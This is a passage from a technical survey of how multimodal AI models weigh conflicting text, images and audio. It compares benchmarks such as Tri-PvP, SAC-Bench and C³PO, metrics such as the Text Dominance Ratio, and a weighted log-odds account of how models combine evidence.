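Gemini, GPT-4o and Ultravox all followed the transcript more often in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese than in any of the European languages. For GPT-4o, difficulty understanding the speech probably contributes, because its accuracy from the recording alone is 96.3% in English but 86.0% in Chinese. When Billa replaced the recordings with their transcripts, the ratio stayed below 2% in every language, so the models' ability to read Chinese isn't the problem.

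Qwen2-Audio shows the opposite pattern, with ratios of 50% to 56% in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese and 64% to 72% in the European languages. It also chose the second option 63.6% of the time. Correcting for this hardly changes its overall ratio, but ratios near 50% on a two-option test could also mean that the model was often guessing.

Adding a negation to the transcript misled every model more than any other type of change. Gemini followed the transcript in 29.2% of these items, compared with 11.6% of items with a changed adjective. The spoken sentence in a negation item has no "not", so the model has to detect the conflict from the word's absence in the audio.

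### What the prompt experiments can show

Billa tested four versions of the conflict prompt on Gemini, using 14,369 English and Japanese items.

| Instruction about the transcript | Text Dominance Ratio |
|---|---|
| It may contain errors, so answer from what you hear | 19.0% |
| Someone deliberately corrupted it | 3.8% |
| Ignore it completely | 7.9% |
| It may contain errors, so first transcribe the recording yourself | 33.0% |

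Billa takes the low ratio for the "corrupted" version as evidence that lowering a model's trust in the text works better than telling it to ignore the text.

A model could also get this result without using the audio. Every question is about the altered fact and has only two options, so a model warned about tampering can reject the transcript's answer and choose the other one. Giving the same warning with correct transcripts would test for this shortcut, because a model using it would get those items wrong.

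The increase when Gemini had to transcribe first is surprising if hearing is the main problem. Billa suggests that writing a transcription makes the model rely more on text. Gemini may also have copied errors from the supplied transcript into its own, which could be checked by reading its transcriptions. This version of the prompt also tells the model to answer from its own transcription instead of from what it hears, so the added transcription step is not the only change.

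### Training the connector or the language model

Billa also fine-tuned Ultravox in two ways to find out which part of the model matters. The first method trained only the connector that passes sound to the language model, and the second trained only small additions to the language model. Billa trained both versions on equal numbers of conflict and aligned items with changed numbers and adjectives, then tested them on 29,263 items with other kinds of change.

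| Version of Ultravox | Text Dominance Ratio | Accuracy, recording alone | Accuracy, aligned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Connector trained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model trained | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Billa concludes that the choice between sources depends more on the language model than on the audio path. The opposite effects fit that conclusion, but the third column casts doubt on it, because after training both versions answer little better than chance from the recording alone. A model that gets 56.3% right from sound seems unlikely to follow the sound on three-quarters of the conflict items by listening to it.

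One explanation is that the training never included prompts without a transcript, so the model lost the ability to handle that format but could still process audio. Another is that the model learned a shortcut. Billa's prompts include a warning only on conflict items. If the training prompts did the same, the model could have learned to reject the transcript's answer whenever the warning appeared, which would also keep its accuracy on aligned items high. Differences between languages make the result harder to explain, as this version's ratio fell to between 8% and 14% in the European languages but stayed around 50% in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese.

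### Why the two measures differ

The Text Influence Rate compares two answers to the same question, one given without the text and one with it. The Text Dominance Ratio uses only the answers given when both sources are present. The two measures can give quite different values for the same behavior.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 two-option questions correctly from the recording alone. After the tester adds an altered transcript that supports the wrong option, 30 of those answers become wrong, and the 40 that were already wrong stay wrong. The Text Influence Rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, is 30/60, or 50%. The Text Dominance Ratio, the share of all answers that match the transcript, is 70/100, or 70%. It includes the 40 unchanged answers, which may be wrong because the model misheard the recordings.

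With more than two options, false text can also cause a model to abandon the right answer for one that neither source supports. This raises the Text Influence Rate but doesn't count toward the Text Dominance Ratio. The first measure is better for finding out whether text does harm, and the second for describing which source the final answers match.

Qwen-Audio-Chat's 98.3% and Gemini's 16.6% are therefore not directly comparable. The instructions also differed, because MCR-BENCH left the model to judge the description, while ALME told it to go by the recording.

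### Conflicts within one recording

Text can also contradict how a voice sounds. Banerjee and colleagues built 3,594 items about emotion, sarcasm and the speaker's identity, such as a woman's voice with a transcript that identifies the speaker as a man. On average, models followed the text on 78% of the conflicts. At least one of them recognized emotions from sound alone no better than chance, so the figure partly reflects failure to recognize vocal cues.

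The conflicting words can also be spoken in the audio itself. In *DEAF*, when the spoken words suggested one emotion and the tone of voice another, the best of seven models named the tone correctly only 14.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four emotions. *When Text Misleads* (2026) uses whole dialogues in which the words suggest one answer and the delivery another. Audio models were right on 33.6% to 46.8% of these items and chose the answer suggested by the words on 29.7% to 39.9%, so at least 13% of the answers matched neither.

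*One Waveform, Two Stories* (Wang, Li and Yoshino, 2026) studies speech that contradicts the sounds around it. For example, a voice might talk about a siren while a dog barks, and the question is about the background sound. Its benchmark, SAC-Bench, mixes synthetic speech with real recordings of 188 kinds of sound to make 616,031 clips. The seven tasks cover which sounds are present, when they occur, and where they come from or move.

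Speech and background sound reach the model through the same audio input, so if the model follows the speech when the two conflict, a preference for the text channel can't be the reason. The reason could be a preference for statements in words or for voices.

The speech-following rate is the share of conflict answers that match the spoken claim, counting only questions where the claim implies a particular answer. In the identity task, the model chooses the background sound from five options. In the order task, it identifies which of two sounds came first.

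| Model | Identity, no speech | Identity, conflicting speech | Speech-following | Order, no speech | Order, conflicting speech | Speech-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.6% | 39.8% | 70.5% | 98.2% | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 88.0% | 32.9% | 80.8% | 72.6% | 7.5% | 92.4% |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 81.4% | 35.6% | 71.5% | 87.4% | 27.6% | 71.8% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 46.7% | 29.1% | 60.9% | 94.0% | 43.6% | 56.4% |
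| Spatial-Omni | 78.2% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 92.7% | 70.5% | 29.5% |

The order task provides better evidence than the identity task. Some of the identity task's conflict clips have no background sound, so the right answer is that there is none, and only silence contradicts the spoken claim. The order task's clips always contain two sounds, and the conflicting clips use the same spoken claim as the agreeing ones but reverse the sounds. The speech always comes after both sounds, so it can't drown them out, but some of its influence may be due to its position.

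Loudness matters too, but it explains only part of the effect. When the speech was 10 decibels quieter than the background sound, models followed the speech on 39% to 66% of the identity questions. When the speech was 10 decibels louder than the sound, that share rose by 12 to 25 percentage points, partly because loud speech makes the sound harder to hear.

A voice can interfere through its movement as well as its words. Spatial-Omni, which can process the direction of sounds, had to choose which of four paths a moving sound followed. Its accuracy fell by 9.9 points when only the path the speaker described was reversed, and by 20.1 points when only the path of the speaker's own voice was reversed.

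Models don't favor speech on every task. When asked whether a sound came before or after the speech, they showed no comparable drop after a false claim about the timing, and two models did better with false claims than with true ones.

All five models have public weights, and the best proprietary models may use sound better. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) compared models' accuracy on original recordings and on synthetic readings of the same words, using questions about features such as stress and pitch. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.4 points higher with the original recordings, and 19 open models scored an average of 3.1 points higher. The paper didn't test conflicts, though, and Gemini 3 Flash named the tone of voice correctly on only 2.7% of the *DEAF* conflicts between words and tone.

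Wang, Li and Yoshino also warned the models that the speaker might be wrong about the sounds. The warning raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 39.8% to 59.3% on identity and from 58.4% to 85.1% on order. It didn't change Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy on identity.

For MOSS-Audio, the same warning cut speech-following from 67.5% to 24.1% on yes-or-no questions about whether a sound was present, but accuracy stayed at about 65%. The model had mostly shifted toward answering "no", so it correctly rejected more absent sounds but missed more present ones. Its speech-following rate alone would have wrongly suggested that it had become much better at recognising sounds.

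## Three-way conflicts among image, audio and text

Omni-modal models accept images, sound and text together, so a single test item can contain conflicting evidence in all three. For example, an item might contain a photograph of a dog, a recording of a cat and a sentence about a sheep, followed by the question "Which animal is this?" Each source must support a different answer, because an answer supported by two sources wouldn't show which one the model had followed.

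Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, built 1,000 items of this kind. They started with XModBench, a collection in which each item's picture, recording and text label describe the same thing, and sorted its contents into six categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. Each new item takes its picture, recording and label from three different categories, with 50 items for each of the 20 possible sets of three. A template turns the label into a sentence, so "bird squawking" becomes "the bird is squawking". The question is always "Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?" The three options, in random order, are the labels of the picture, the recording and the sentence.

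Every option belongs to exactly one source, so a model that guessed would follow each source on about a third of the items. Yan and colleagues summarize the answers with the Modality Selection Rate:

Modality Selection Rate of a source = (answers that match the source) / (all items)

Guessing would give a text rate of one third in a three-way test and one half in a two-way test, so a rate of 40% would be above chance in the first and below chance in the second. With 1,000 three-way items, luck alone could move a guessing model's rate about 3 points in either direction.

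### Images ahead of text, and text ahead of audio

Eight of the ten models followed the image on more than half of items, and Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 82%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, followed the text on 52%. Every model followed the recording on less than 21% of items, and Ming-Lite-Omni did so on 1%.

Yan and colleagues also tested the sources in pairs. All ten models followed the image more often than the text or the audio, and the text more often than the audio. The preference for text over audio agrees with most of the two-way audio tests, but the preference for images over text is hard to reconcile with a general preference for text. The text even had an advantage, because the sentence nearly repeats one of the answer options, while the model has to recognize what is in the photograph.

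Yan and colleagues describe this as a shift away from the text preference of older vision-language models. Adding sound may explain little of the shift, though, because the larger vision-language models on VTK-Bench also followed the image far more often than the text.

The results for pairs don't fully predict the three-way results. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni favored the image over the text when given only those two, but favored the text when audio was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro favored text over audio in the paired test. With all three sources, it followed the image on 72% of the items and the text on only 7%. The remaining 21% or so covers answers that followed the audio and any unusable answers. If most of these followed the audio, adding an image reversed the model's ranking of text and audio.

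The question asks what the example is "mainly about", so these rates measure which source a model treats as the main subject more than which one it believes. A photograph of a bus, a recording of a bird and the sentence "the guitar is playing" could all be accurate records of the same street, so a model can choose one without disbelieving the others. The rates also include items whose sound the model can't recognize. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one of the ten models, could name only about a third of the sounds in MMA-Bench without the picture, so poor recognition probably explains some of its low audio-following rate.

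### A benchmark on which text matters most

Al Nazi and colleagues found that text influenced all ten omni-modal models they tested more than video or audio did. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 points for replacing only the video and almost nothing for replacing only the audio. When they replaced two of the three sources, accuracy averaged 79.6% if the text was left intact, 68.7% if the video was and 36.4% if the audio was.

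Both studies tested MiniCPM-o 2.6. It mostly followed the image in one and relied most on text in the other, so at least part of the difference must come from the tests.

One reason may be that Al Nazi and colleagues' questions have a right answer, such as the number of strings on a guitar. If the sound of thunder and a picture of a dog replace the guitar's sound and picture, neither shows how many strings a guitar has. Human annotators could mark an item as unanswerable when the evidence was tied, but did so for fewer than 2% of the items with two replaced sources. The replacements therefore seldom supported a competing option, and the model mainly had to find the source that fitted the question. The texts were also narrative passages instead of single sentences, which probably added to their influence.

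### Photographs and statements

Both studies compare written statements with photographs or video, so a model that follows the photograph may favor images over text or direct evidence over statements. Tri-PvP, by Piao and colleagues, separates these two preferences. They call a photograph or a natural sound perceptual evidence and a statement propositional evidence. A statement can be ordinary text, a picture of written words or speech.

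The dataset starts with 2,000 sets of three competing labels, divided equally among animals, emotions, environments and musical instruments. Each set appears in four versions, for 8,000 items in total. The image is either a photograph or a sentence on a plain white background, and the audio is either a natural sound or a synthetic voice making a statement. The text is always a statement. Because the labels stay the same across the four versions, differences in results between versions can't come from the choice of labels.

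The questions avoid words such as "see" and "hear", and the models answer in their own words. Another model, GPT-5.4 nano, then sorts the responses into eight categories. Three are for responses that match one source, three for those that match two, and one for those that match none. The eighth, labelled "no bias", is for responses that acknowledge the conflict, list all three sources without choosing, or decline to answer. The researchers checked 800 of these classifications and agreed with 97.1%.

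The table shows how often four of the five models followed only the image or only the audio, with the sources in the order image, audio, text.

| Model and source followed | Photograph, natural sound | Photograph, speech | Written words, natural sound | Written words, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, image | 68.9% | 85.1% | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, audio | 4.2% | 2.0% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
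| Qwen3-Omni, image | 73.4% | 79.2% | 40.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, audio | 4.8% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, image | 59.1% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 43.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, audio | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, image | 60.3% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, audio | 0.9% | 25.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

In every version, all four models followed the image more often than any other source, even when all three sources were statements, so the form of the evidence can't fully explain the lean toward images. Form still matters, because every model in the table except Gemma 4 followed photographs more often than written words.

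The fifth model, Qwen2.5-Omni, shows the largest drop. With speech as the audio, its image-following fell from 49.7% to 12.7% when written words replaced the photograph, making all three sources statements. Averaged over all six possible orders of the sources, "no bias" answers, in which the model didn't choose among the sources, rose from 26.6% to 55.7%, while text-following and audio-following each rose by only about a point.

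Changing the audio can also affect whether a model follows the image or the text. When the image showed written words, replacing a natural sound with speech raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash followed the image from 37.6% to 73.6%, and lowered the rate at which it followed the text from 33.6% to 4.6%. Separate effects of image form and audio form can't explain this result.

### The order of the sources

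Part of the drop in how often Qwen2.5-Omni follows the image depends on the image coming first. When Piao and colleagues put the image last, just before the question, the rate fell only from 55.7% to 44.0%.

Order also explains why Gemma 4 seemed to be an exception. With the image last and speech as the audio, it followed the image 66.2% of the time for photographs and 46.1% for written words. Averaged over all six orders, the rates were 57.3% and 46.5%. Piao and colleagues tested order only on these two models, so the other three may have similar biases.

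The order of the sources also affects answers in two-way tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same evidence, different judgments*, swapped the order of conflicting sources while keeping the instructions in place. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, answers agreed with the image or recording 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points more often when it came after the text than when it came before.

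This seems to contradict Deng and colleagues, who found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the image came last. But in their prompt, the instructions and the warning about errors moved with the text. Li, Wang and colleagues found that putting the image last lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's image-following by 28.6 points when the instructions moved too, and raised it by 9.5 points when they stayed at the start.

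MCR-BENCH originally presented the recording and the text in a fixed order. In a rerun, putting the recording after the false description raised accuracy on vocal sounds from 12.7% to 64.0%, but on the sound questions only from 1.4% to 18.4%. Position therefore accounts for much of the apparent text preference on vocal sounds and far less of it on the sound questions.

### Does encoder training explain the pattern?

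Piao and colleagues conclude that most models respond more to perceptual evidence than to statements in images, but do the reverse in audio. They suggest that this difference comes from how developers train the encoders. Image encoders generally learn to capture what pictures show, while audio encoders often learn speech recognition first, which teaches them to recover words. If this explanation is right, each encoder is best at passing on the kind of evidence it learned to process.

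The image half of the pattern is fairly well supported, especially since balancing the order removes the Gemma 4 exception, but the evidence for the audio half is weaker. Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5-Omni follow speech more than natural sounds, even when results are averaged over the six orders. But when the image contained written words, Qwen3-Omni followed natural sounds 17.2% of the time and speech only 5.5%, while Gemini 3 Flash followed them 17.2% and 1.1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash also followed speech slightly less than natural sounds when the image was a photograph.

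Even a pattern without exceptions wouldn't establish the cause, because Piao and colleagues compared already trained models and didn't vary how the encoders were trained. They rightly present the explanation as a hypothesis.

Written words in an image could lose influence for other reasons. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models often do worse when the same text is supplied as an image instead of ordinary text, and attributes this mainly to less step-by-step reasoning, not to poor vision. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) also found an accuracy gap, averaging 15.2 points on knowledge questions with no other image and 10.5 points on tasks that included another image. These tasks are harder than reading one short sentence on a white background, as in Tri-PvP, so the gap for Tri-PvP items is probably smaller.

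It may also be sensible for a model to give a photograph of a dog more weight than a picture of the words "a dog". But the same reasoning would favor a real bark over a voice mentioning a dog, so it can't explain why Gemma 4 follows speech more than natural sounds. Gemma 4 may simply recognize speech more easily, which single-source controls could test.

Running Tri-PvP on models without separately trained encoders, such as Gemma 4 12B, would test the hypothesis better. If these models showed the same pattern, separate encoder training would be a less likely cause.

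### Audio can still change answers

Models may still use sound despite the low audio-following rates. In *When Audio and Video Mislead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three omni-modal models to identify speakers' emotions in two collections of dialogue. They kept the transcript fixed and replaced the sound, the video or both with material from an unrelated conversation.

On one collection, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 61.9% from the transcript and earlier dialogue alone, and 62.8% with the matching sound and video added. It scored 59.0% with the wrong sound and 62.3% with the wrong video. The wrong sound changed 15% of its answers, even though the correct sound and video together had raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Measuring a source only by how much it improves accuracy would therefore understate its influence.

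A fall in accuracy after a swap doesn't always mean that the new material misled the model, because the swap also removes useful evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested the models with the source left out. Swapping both sound and video took Qwen2.5-Omni below its transcript-only score, so the wrong material did harm. On the other collection, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 47.8% with the matching sound and video, 46.0% with the wrong ones and 45.1% with neither, so the loss of useful evidence is enough to explain the fall.

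*AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) found a clearer exception to the low ranking of audio. When the emotions in a video and its soundtrack conflicted, models typically followed the audio, even though it wasn't more reliable overall. Models may rely on sound more for questions about a speaker's emotion than for questions about an object.

Simply amplifying the audio doesn't make a model follow it. Piao and colleagues tried this on Gemma 4 by calculating the scores for each possible next token twice, once from all three sources and once from the recording alone, and combining them:

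new score = 1.5 × (score from the recording alone) − 0.5 × (score from all sources)

When all three sources were statements, this cut image-following from 74.9% to 38.8%, but audio-following hardly changed (5.4% to 5.5%). "No bias" answers rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. With a photograph and speech, audio-following fell from 25.4% to 16.6%, and text-following rose from 9.0% to 22.5%.

### Conflicting and complementary evidence

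A model that follows one source and ignores the rest will also struggle when the answer is spread across several sources. *C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both complementary and conflicting sources. In a complementary item, a silent video shows someone washing vegetables and then chopping them, while the narration begins with the chopping, and the model must name the missing first step. In a conflict item, a man drops a television because he loses his grip, but a voice says that he tripped over a toolbox.

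The dataset has 3,404 items built from 25 templates, with different combinations of video, images and audio. Unlike Tri-PvP, it has one correct answer for each item. The table combines the published scores across difficulty levels, weighted by number of items.

| Model | Complementary evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 71.0% |
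| Qwen3-Omni | 56.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 21.2% | 27.6% |

People scored 88.6% on a sample of 250 items. The Qwen3-Omni figures are less certain than the rest because they imply an overall score of 48.4%, but the published score is 44.0%. The comparison may favor the Gemini models because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and planned the added material.

Conflicting evidence isn't always harder for models than complementary evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues report that every model does better with complementary evidence at the simpler levels, but at the simplest level Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 do slightly or clearly better with conflicting evidence.

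The kind of conflict matters more. Ten open models averaged 61.6% on items with a spoken disclaimer, such as a warning that the ruler in the picture is only illustrative, but 5.5% on items like the dropped television. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the disclaimer tells the model which evidence to discount, and that those items also include an extra image that can settle the disagreement. The television items have neither, so it's unclear from the scores whether the disclaimer or the extra image helps more.

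Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86% to 95% of the open models' failures to relying on one source and ignoring the others. Their breakdown by template gives a lower share for most of the six templates, and only 42% for the disclaimer items. The figures are compatible if the 86% to 95% range excludes failures that fit neither of their two main explanations, relying on one source and combining several incompletely.

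The source that misleads models also changes with the template. When the background sound didn't fit the scene, 52% of the failures came from relying on the audio. When a spoken claim gave a false cause, 67% came from relying on text or prior expectations. Because that claim was spoken, "text" in this breakdown isn't the same as the text channel in Tri-PvP.

### What each answer format misses

A multiple-choice item with one option per source forces the model to choose one source. Yan and colleagues' format therefore can't record an answer that reports the conflict, combines two sources or matches none. Qwen2.5-Omni gave "no bias" answers to 60.1% of the Tri-PvP items made entirely of statements and followed the image on 12.7%. If it had been forced to choose a source in the "no bias" cases, its image-following rate could have been anywhere from 12.7% to 72.8%.

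Answer options can also help a model work out what the sources contain. Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options from their questions for two versions of Qwen3-Omni. Accuracy fell by 25 points when the sources agreed and by more than 60 points when two of the three had been replaced. Text still had the most influence and audio the least, so the options did not create that ranking.

Open-ended questions avoid these problems but don't show which source a model would follow if it had to choose. They also have no simple chance level like one third, and a person or model has to interpret the answers. *C³PO* uses Qwen3-Omni as its judge, and the judge's verdicts on four models' answers matched Gemini 3 Flash's 93% of the time. But the judge only decides whether an answer is correct, so further analysis is needed to tell which source a model followed when it answered wrongly.

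Tri-PvP's eight categories keep more of this information, but "no bias" still combines very different responses. When all three sources were statements, 84% of Qwen2.5-Omni's "no bias" answers included a refusal or a request for clarification. Only 1% of Gemini 3 Flash's did, while 84% listed what all three sources contained.

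## How the strength of each source changes the answer

Suppose two models both follow whichever source is clearer to them. The first reads images well, and the photograph is clearer to it than the caption on 70 of 100 conflict items. The second reads images poorly, and the photograph is clearer to it on only 30. Their image-following rates are 70% and 30%, so a benchmark would show opposite preferences even though they use the same rule.

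Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, found a real pair of models that a simple rate ranks wrongly. They used questions about colored shapes and adjusted the difficulty of each source separately. The pictures became harder as the target shape shrank or disappeared behind others. The text went from "The square is blue" to a statement that the square shares its color with a morpho butterfly's wings. For each source alone, they measured the entropy of the model's answer, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one word and high when it spreads it over many. With H_t for the text and H_v for the image, the relative uncertainty of the text is:

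2 × (H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

All six models followed the text steadily less often as this number rose. The researchers took a model's underlying preference to be its "balance point", the value at which it follows each source half the time. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often overall than Qwen2.5-VL did, but it was also better at reading these images, so the image was the easier source for it on more of the items. Qwen2.5-VL kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier, which suggests a stronger underlying preference for images.

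A weakness of the balance point is that it relies on relative uncertainty, which doesn't measure how uncertain the model is overall. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same relative uncertainty as 0.5 and 1.5, although in the first case the model is almost certain about both sources. The balance points also moved somewhat when the researchers separated high-entropy items from low-entropy ones.

### Adding up the evidence

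Barua and colleagues measured the effect of source strength more exactly, using 2,765 conflict items from DocVQA, VQAv2 and RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from none to all. Combining these levels gave 36 versions of each item.

Their measure is the log-odds between the two competing answers, in the notation of the sky item:

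s_J = log [P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q)]

A score of 0 means that the model gives both answers the same probability. At about 0.7, the answer supported by the text is twice as probable as the one supported by the image. A negative score means that the image-supported answer is more probable. Unlike a count of answers, the score shows how close each decision was.

Blurring the image moved the scores toward the text, and scrambling the passage moved them toward the image. The change was usually gradual, but on the scanned documents even the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image to the text, probably because it destroys small print.

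To explain these shifts, the researchers borrowed a model from the study of human perception. Heller showed in 1983 that touch can become the dominant sense when vision is blurred. Later studies found that people weight each sense according to its reliability, often close to optimally.

The derivation starts with Bayes' rule, which splits the score into the evidence and the prior, the model's leaning when it has only the question:

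s_J = log [P(t, v | a_T) / P(t, v | a_V)] + π₀

where π₀ = log [P(a_T | q) / P(a_V | q)]. (From here on, every probability is also conditional on the question.) The next step assumes that the text and image are independent once the answer is fixed, so P(t, v | a) = P(t | a) × P(v | a). The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀

Here e_T is the evidence from the text and e_V the evidence from the image. Both have to be calculated from the single-source controls. When only the text is present, the log-odds s_T equal e_T + π₀, so e_T = s_T − π₀. Likewise, e_V = s_V − π₀. Adding s_T and s_V would count the prior, π₀, twice.

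A model may also give one source more influence than its evidence warrants. The last step therefore adds a weight for each modality, fitted separately for each model and dataset:

s_J = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Suppose the text evidence is 4 and the image evidence is −3, with weights of 0.6 for text and 0.7 for the image, and a prior of 0. The score is 0.6 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3, which gives the text-supported answer a probability of about 57%. The model follows the text even though it weights the image more heavily. If replacing some words cuts the text evidence to 3, the score becomes −0.3 and the model follows the image, although its weights haven't changed.

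### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source was damaged. They then predicted the scores of different items in the other 25 versions, where both sources were damaged. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that each rule accounts for. The second rule sets both weights to 1, and the third uses only the more confident source.

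| Model | Fitted weights | Both weights 1 | More confident source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.800 | 0.477 | 0.452 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.692 | 0.504 | 0.472 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.860 | 0.625 | 0.592 |

The last column is the most informative because the shift from image to text as the image blurred can't by itself show whether models blend the two. A model that always followed its more confident source would shift in the same direction. That rule fit the data worse, which is good evidence that models do blend them. The independence assumption also held up, since adding a term that let one source's influence depend on the other raised R² by at most 0.001.

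Larger versions of three of the models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results (0.76 to 0.87). The weights also worked for other kinds of damage. In a second experiment, black pixels covered part of the image, and passages were rewritten to be vaguer but still fluent. For example, a passage that named the ski brand Rossignol became one about "well-known French winter sports gear". Weights from the blur experiment predicted the new scores almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² at most 0.021 lower. This suggests that the rule is not limited to scrambled words, which are an unusual kind of bad text.

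The main test leaves out the undamaged items, which most conflict benchmarks use. A second test with all 36 versions included them and gave R² values of 0.67 to 0.85, so the omission makes little difference overall. But a good fit across such a wide range of damage doesn't guarantee that we can predict which answer a model will choose on a single undamaged item, especially when the two sources are nearly balanced.

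The scores match the models' ordinary answers even less closely. The researchers let the models reason and then choose between the two answers as lettered options. They asked each question twice, swapping the letters the second time, and dropped the 20% to 25% of pairs in which the choice changed. On the rest, the choice matched the sign of the score 75% to 82% of the time. For the third of cases with scores closest to zero, it matched only 63% to 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

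### Stronger evidence or a heavier weight

With undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence for every model on every dataset. But GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images. Gemma3-4B gave the two about equal weight or gave text slightly more. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text up to 45% more weight than images, though the difference was much smaller when the researchers fitted the weights to averages instead of single items.

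Qwen3.5-4B on VQAv2 closely resembles the invented case above. Its text evidence averaged 6.13 with a weight of 0.426, and its image evidence averaged −3.01 with a weight of 0.756. The weighted contributions are 2.61 for the text and −2.28 for the image. Adding these to the average prior of −0.15 gives 0.18, so the model leans slightly toward the text even though it weights images much more heavily.

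The same arithmetic explains how one model can appear to favor images on one dataset and text on another. For Qwen3.5-4B, the weighted text contribution was 0.95 times the image contribution on the documents, 1.14 times on VQAv2 and 1.94 times on RealworldQA. The model gave images more weight than text on all three, but the text's advantage in strength of evidence grew from the documents to VQAv2 to RealworldQA.

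Barua and colleagues give this advantage as the main reason for "blind faith in text". Their explanation is a persuasive account of how the sources combine, but it doesn't show that the models rely on text to a sensible degree. In this scheme, a source's "evidence" is how far it moves the model when it is the only source. A model that treated every sentence it read as true would have very high text evidence but could still have a normal text weight, because the scheme would count the model's credulity as the strength of the passage.

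The strength of the image evidence also depends on how the experimenters prepared the images. They shrank every image to about 276,000 pixels to make the datasets comparable, but the document scans had originally averaged about 15 times that many. Some of the text's advantage on DocVQA may therefore come from shrinking the scans. Even without blur, the models preferred the intended answer on only 69% to 91% of items when given the image alone, compared with 92% to 96% when given the text alone.

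### A source can be readable and still lose

Pan and colleagues' blurring experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B shows how misleading accuracy on a single source can be. The table also shows the model's answers when each of the 2,000 photographs came with a false description.

| Blur radius | Image alone, correct | Conflict, image-following | Conflict, text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.40% | 47.25% | 42.20% |
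| 2 pixels | 84.10% | 40.00% | 49.25% |
| 5 pixels | 77.35% | 14.10% | 73.95% |
| 10 pixels | 65.10% | 3.20% | 84.65% |

At the heaviest blur, the model answered 65.10% of the items correctly from the image alone, but gave the image's answer on only 3.20% when the text disagreed. On at least 61.9% of the items, therefore, it answered correctly from the blurred image alone but gave a different answer under conflict.

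Suppose that blur reduces the image evidence from −4 to −1 in log-odds, with both weights at 1 and no prior. The model still answers correctly from the image alone, because the score stays negative. But if the text evidence is 3, blur moves the combined score from −1 to 2, and the answer switches. Accuracy depends only on whether the score has the correct sign, so image-only accuracy can stay high while the image evidence loses most of its strength.

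A single-source control shows that a model can read a source, but does little to measure how strongly the source supports the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that filters that keep only items a model answers correctly from each source still mix high-confidence answers with low-confidence ones. Reporting the log-odds from the controls would distinguish them wherever the model's probabilities are available.

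Pan and colleagues also steered a model toward a chosen source by adjusting 30 of its more than 1,000 attention heads. On the unblurred items, this raised the rate at which the model followed the image from 47.25% to 79.50%.

### Damaging the image or the text

*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) compared damaging the image with damaging the text and found that which change does more harm depends on the task. The effects might have been similar if models relied less on any source that became hard to read.

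The first two sets of items come from GSM8K and SVAMP, collections of arithmetic word problems. Each item presents one problem as a picture of its text and a different problem as ordinary text, so the answer shows which problem the model solved. The third set, ChartQA-Conflict, has 229 items that pair a chart with a written report. In one, the question is about California's poverty rate in 2019, which is 11.8 in the chart and 14.8 in the report. The prompts call the two sources A and B, with the labels swapped between items.

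The researchers damaged one source at a time in three steps. The images received blur and, at the higher levels, random noise. In the text, a program deleted or replaced 8%, 18% and finally 35% of the characters. For each item, they measured how far the log-odds moved toward the intact source between no damage and the heaviest damage:

A = (shift when the text is damaged) − (shift when the image is damaged)

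A positive value means that damaging the text has the larger effect. The table shows the median for each model.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ChartQA-Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +1.11 | +1.39 | −1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 |
| Idefics3-8B | +3.88 | +6.00 | −2.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.95 | +3.52 | −1.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.62 | +1.23 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +1.31 | +3.55 | −0.96 |

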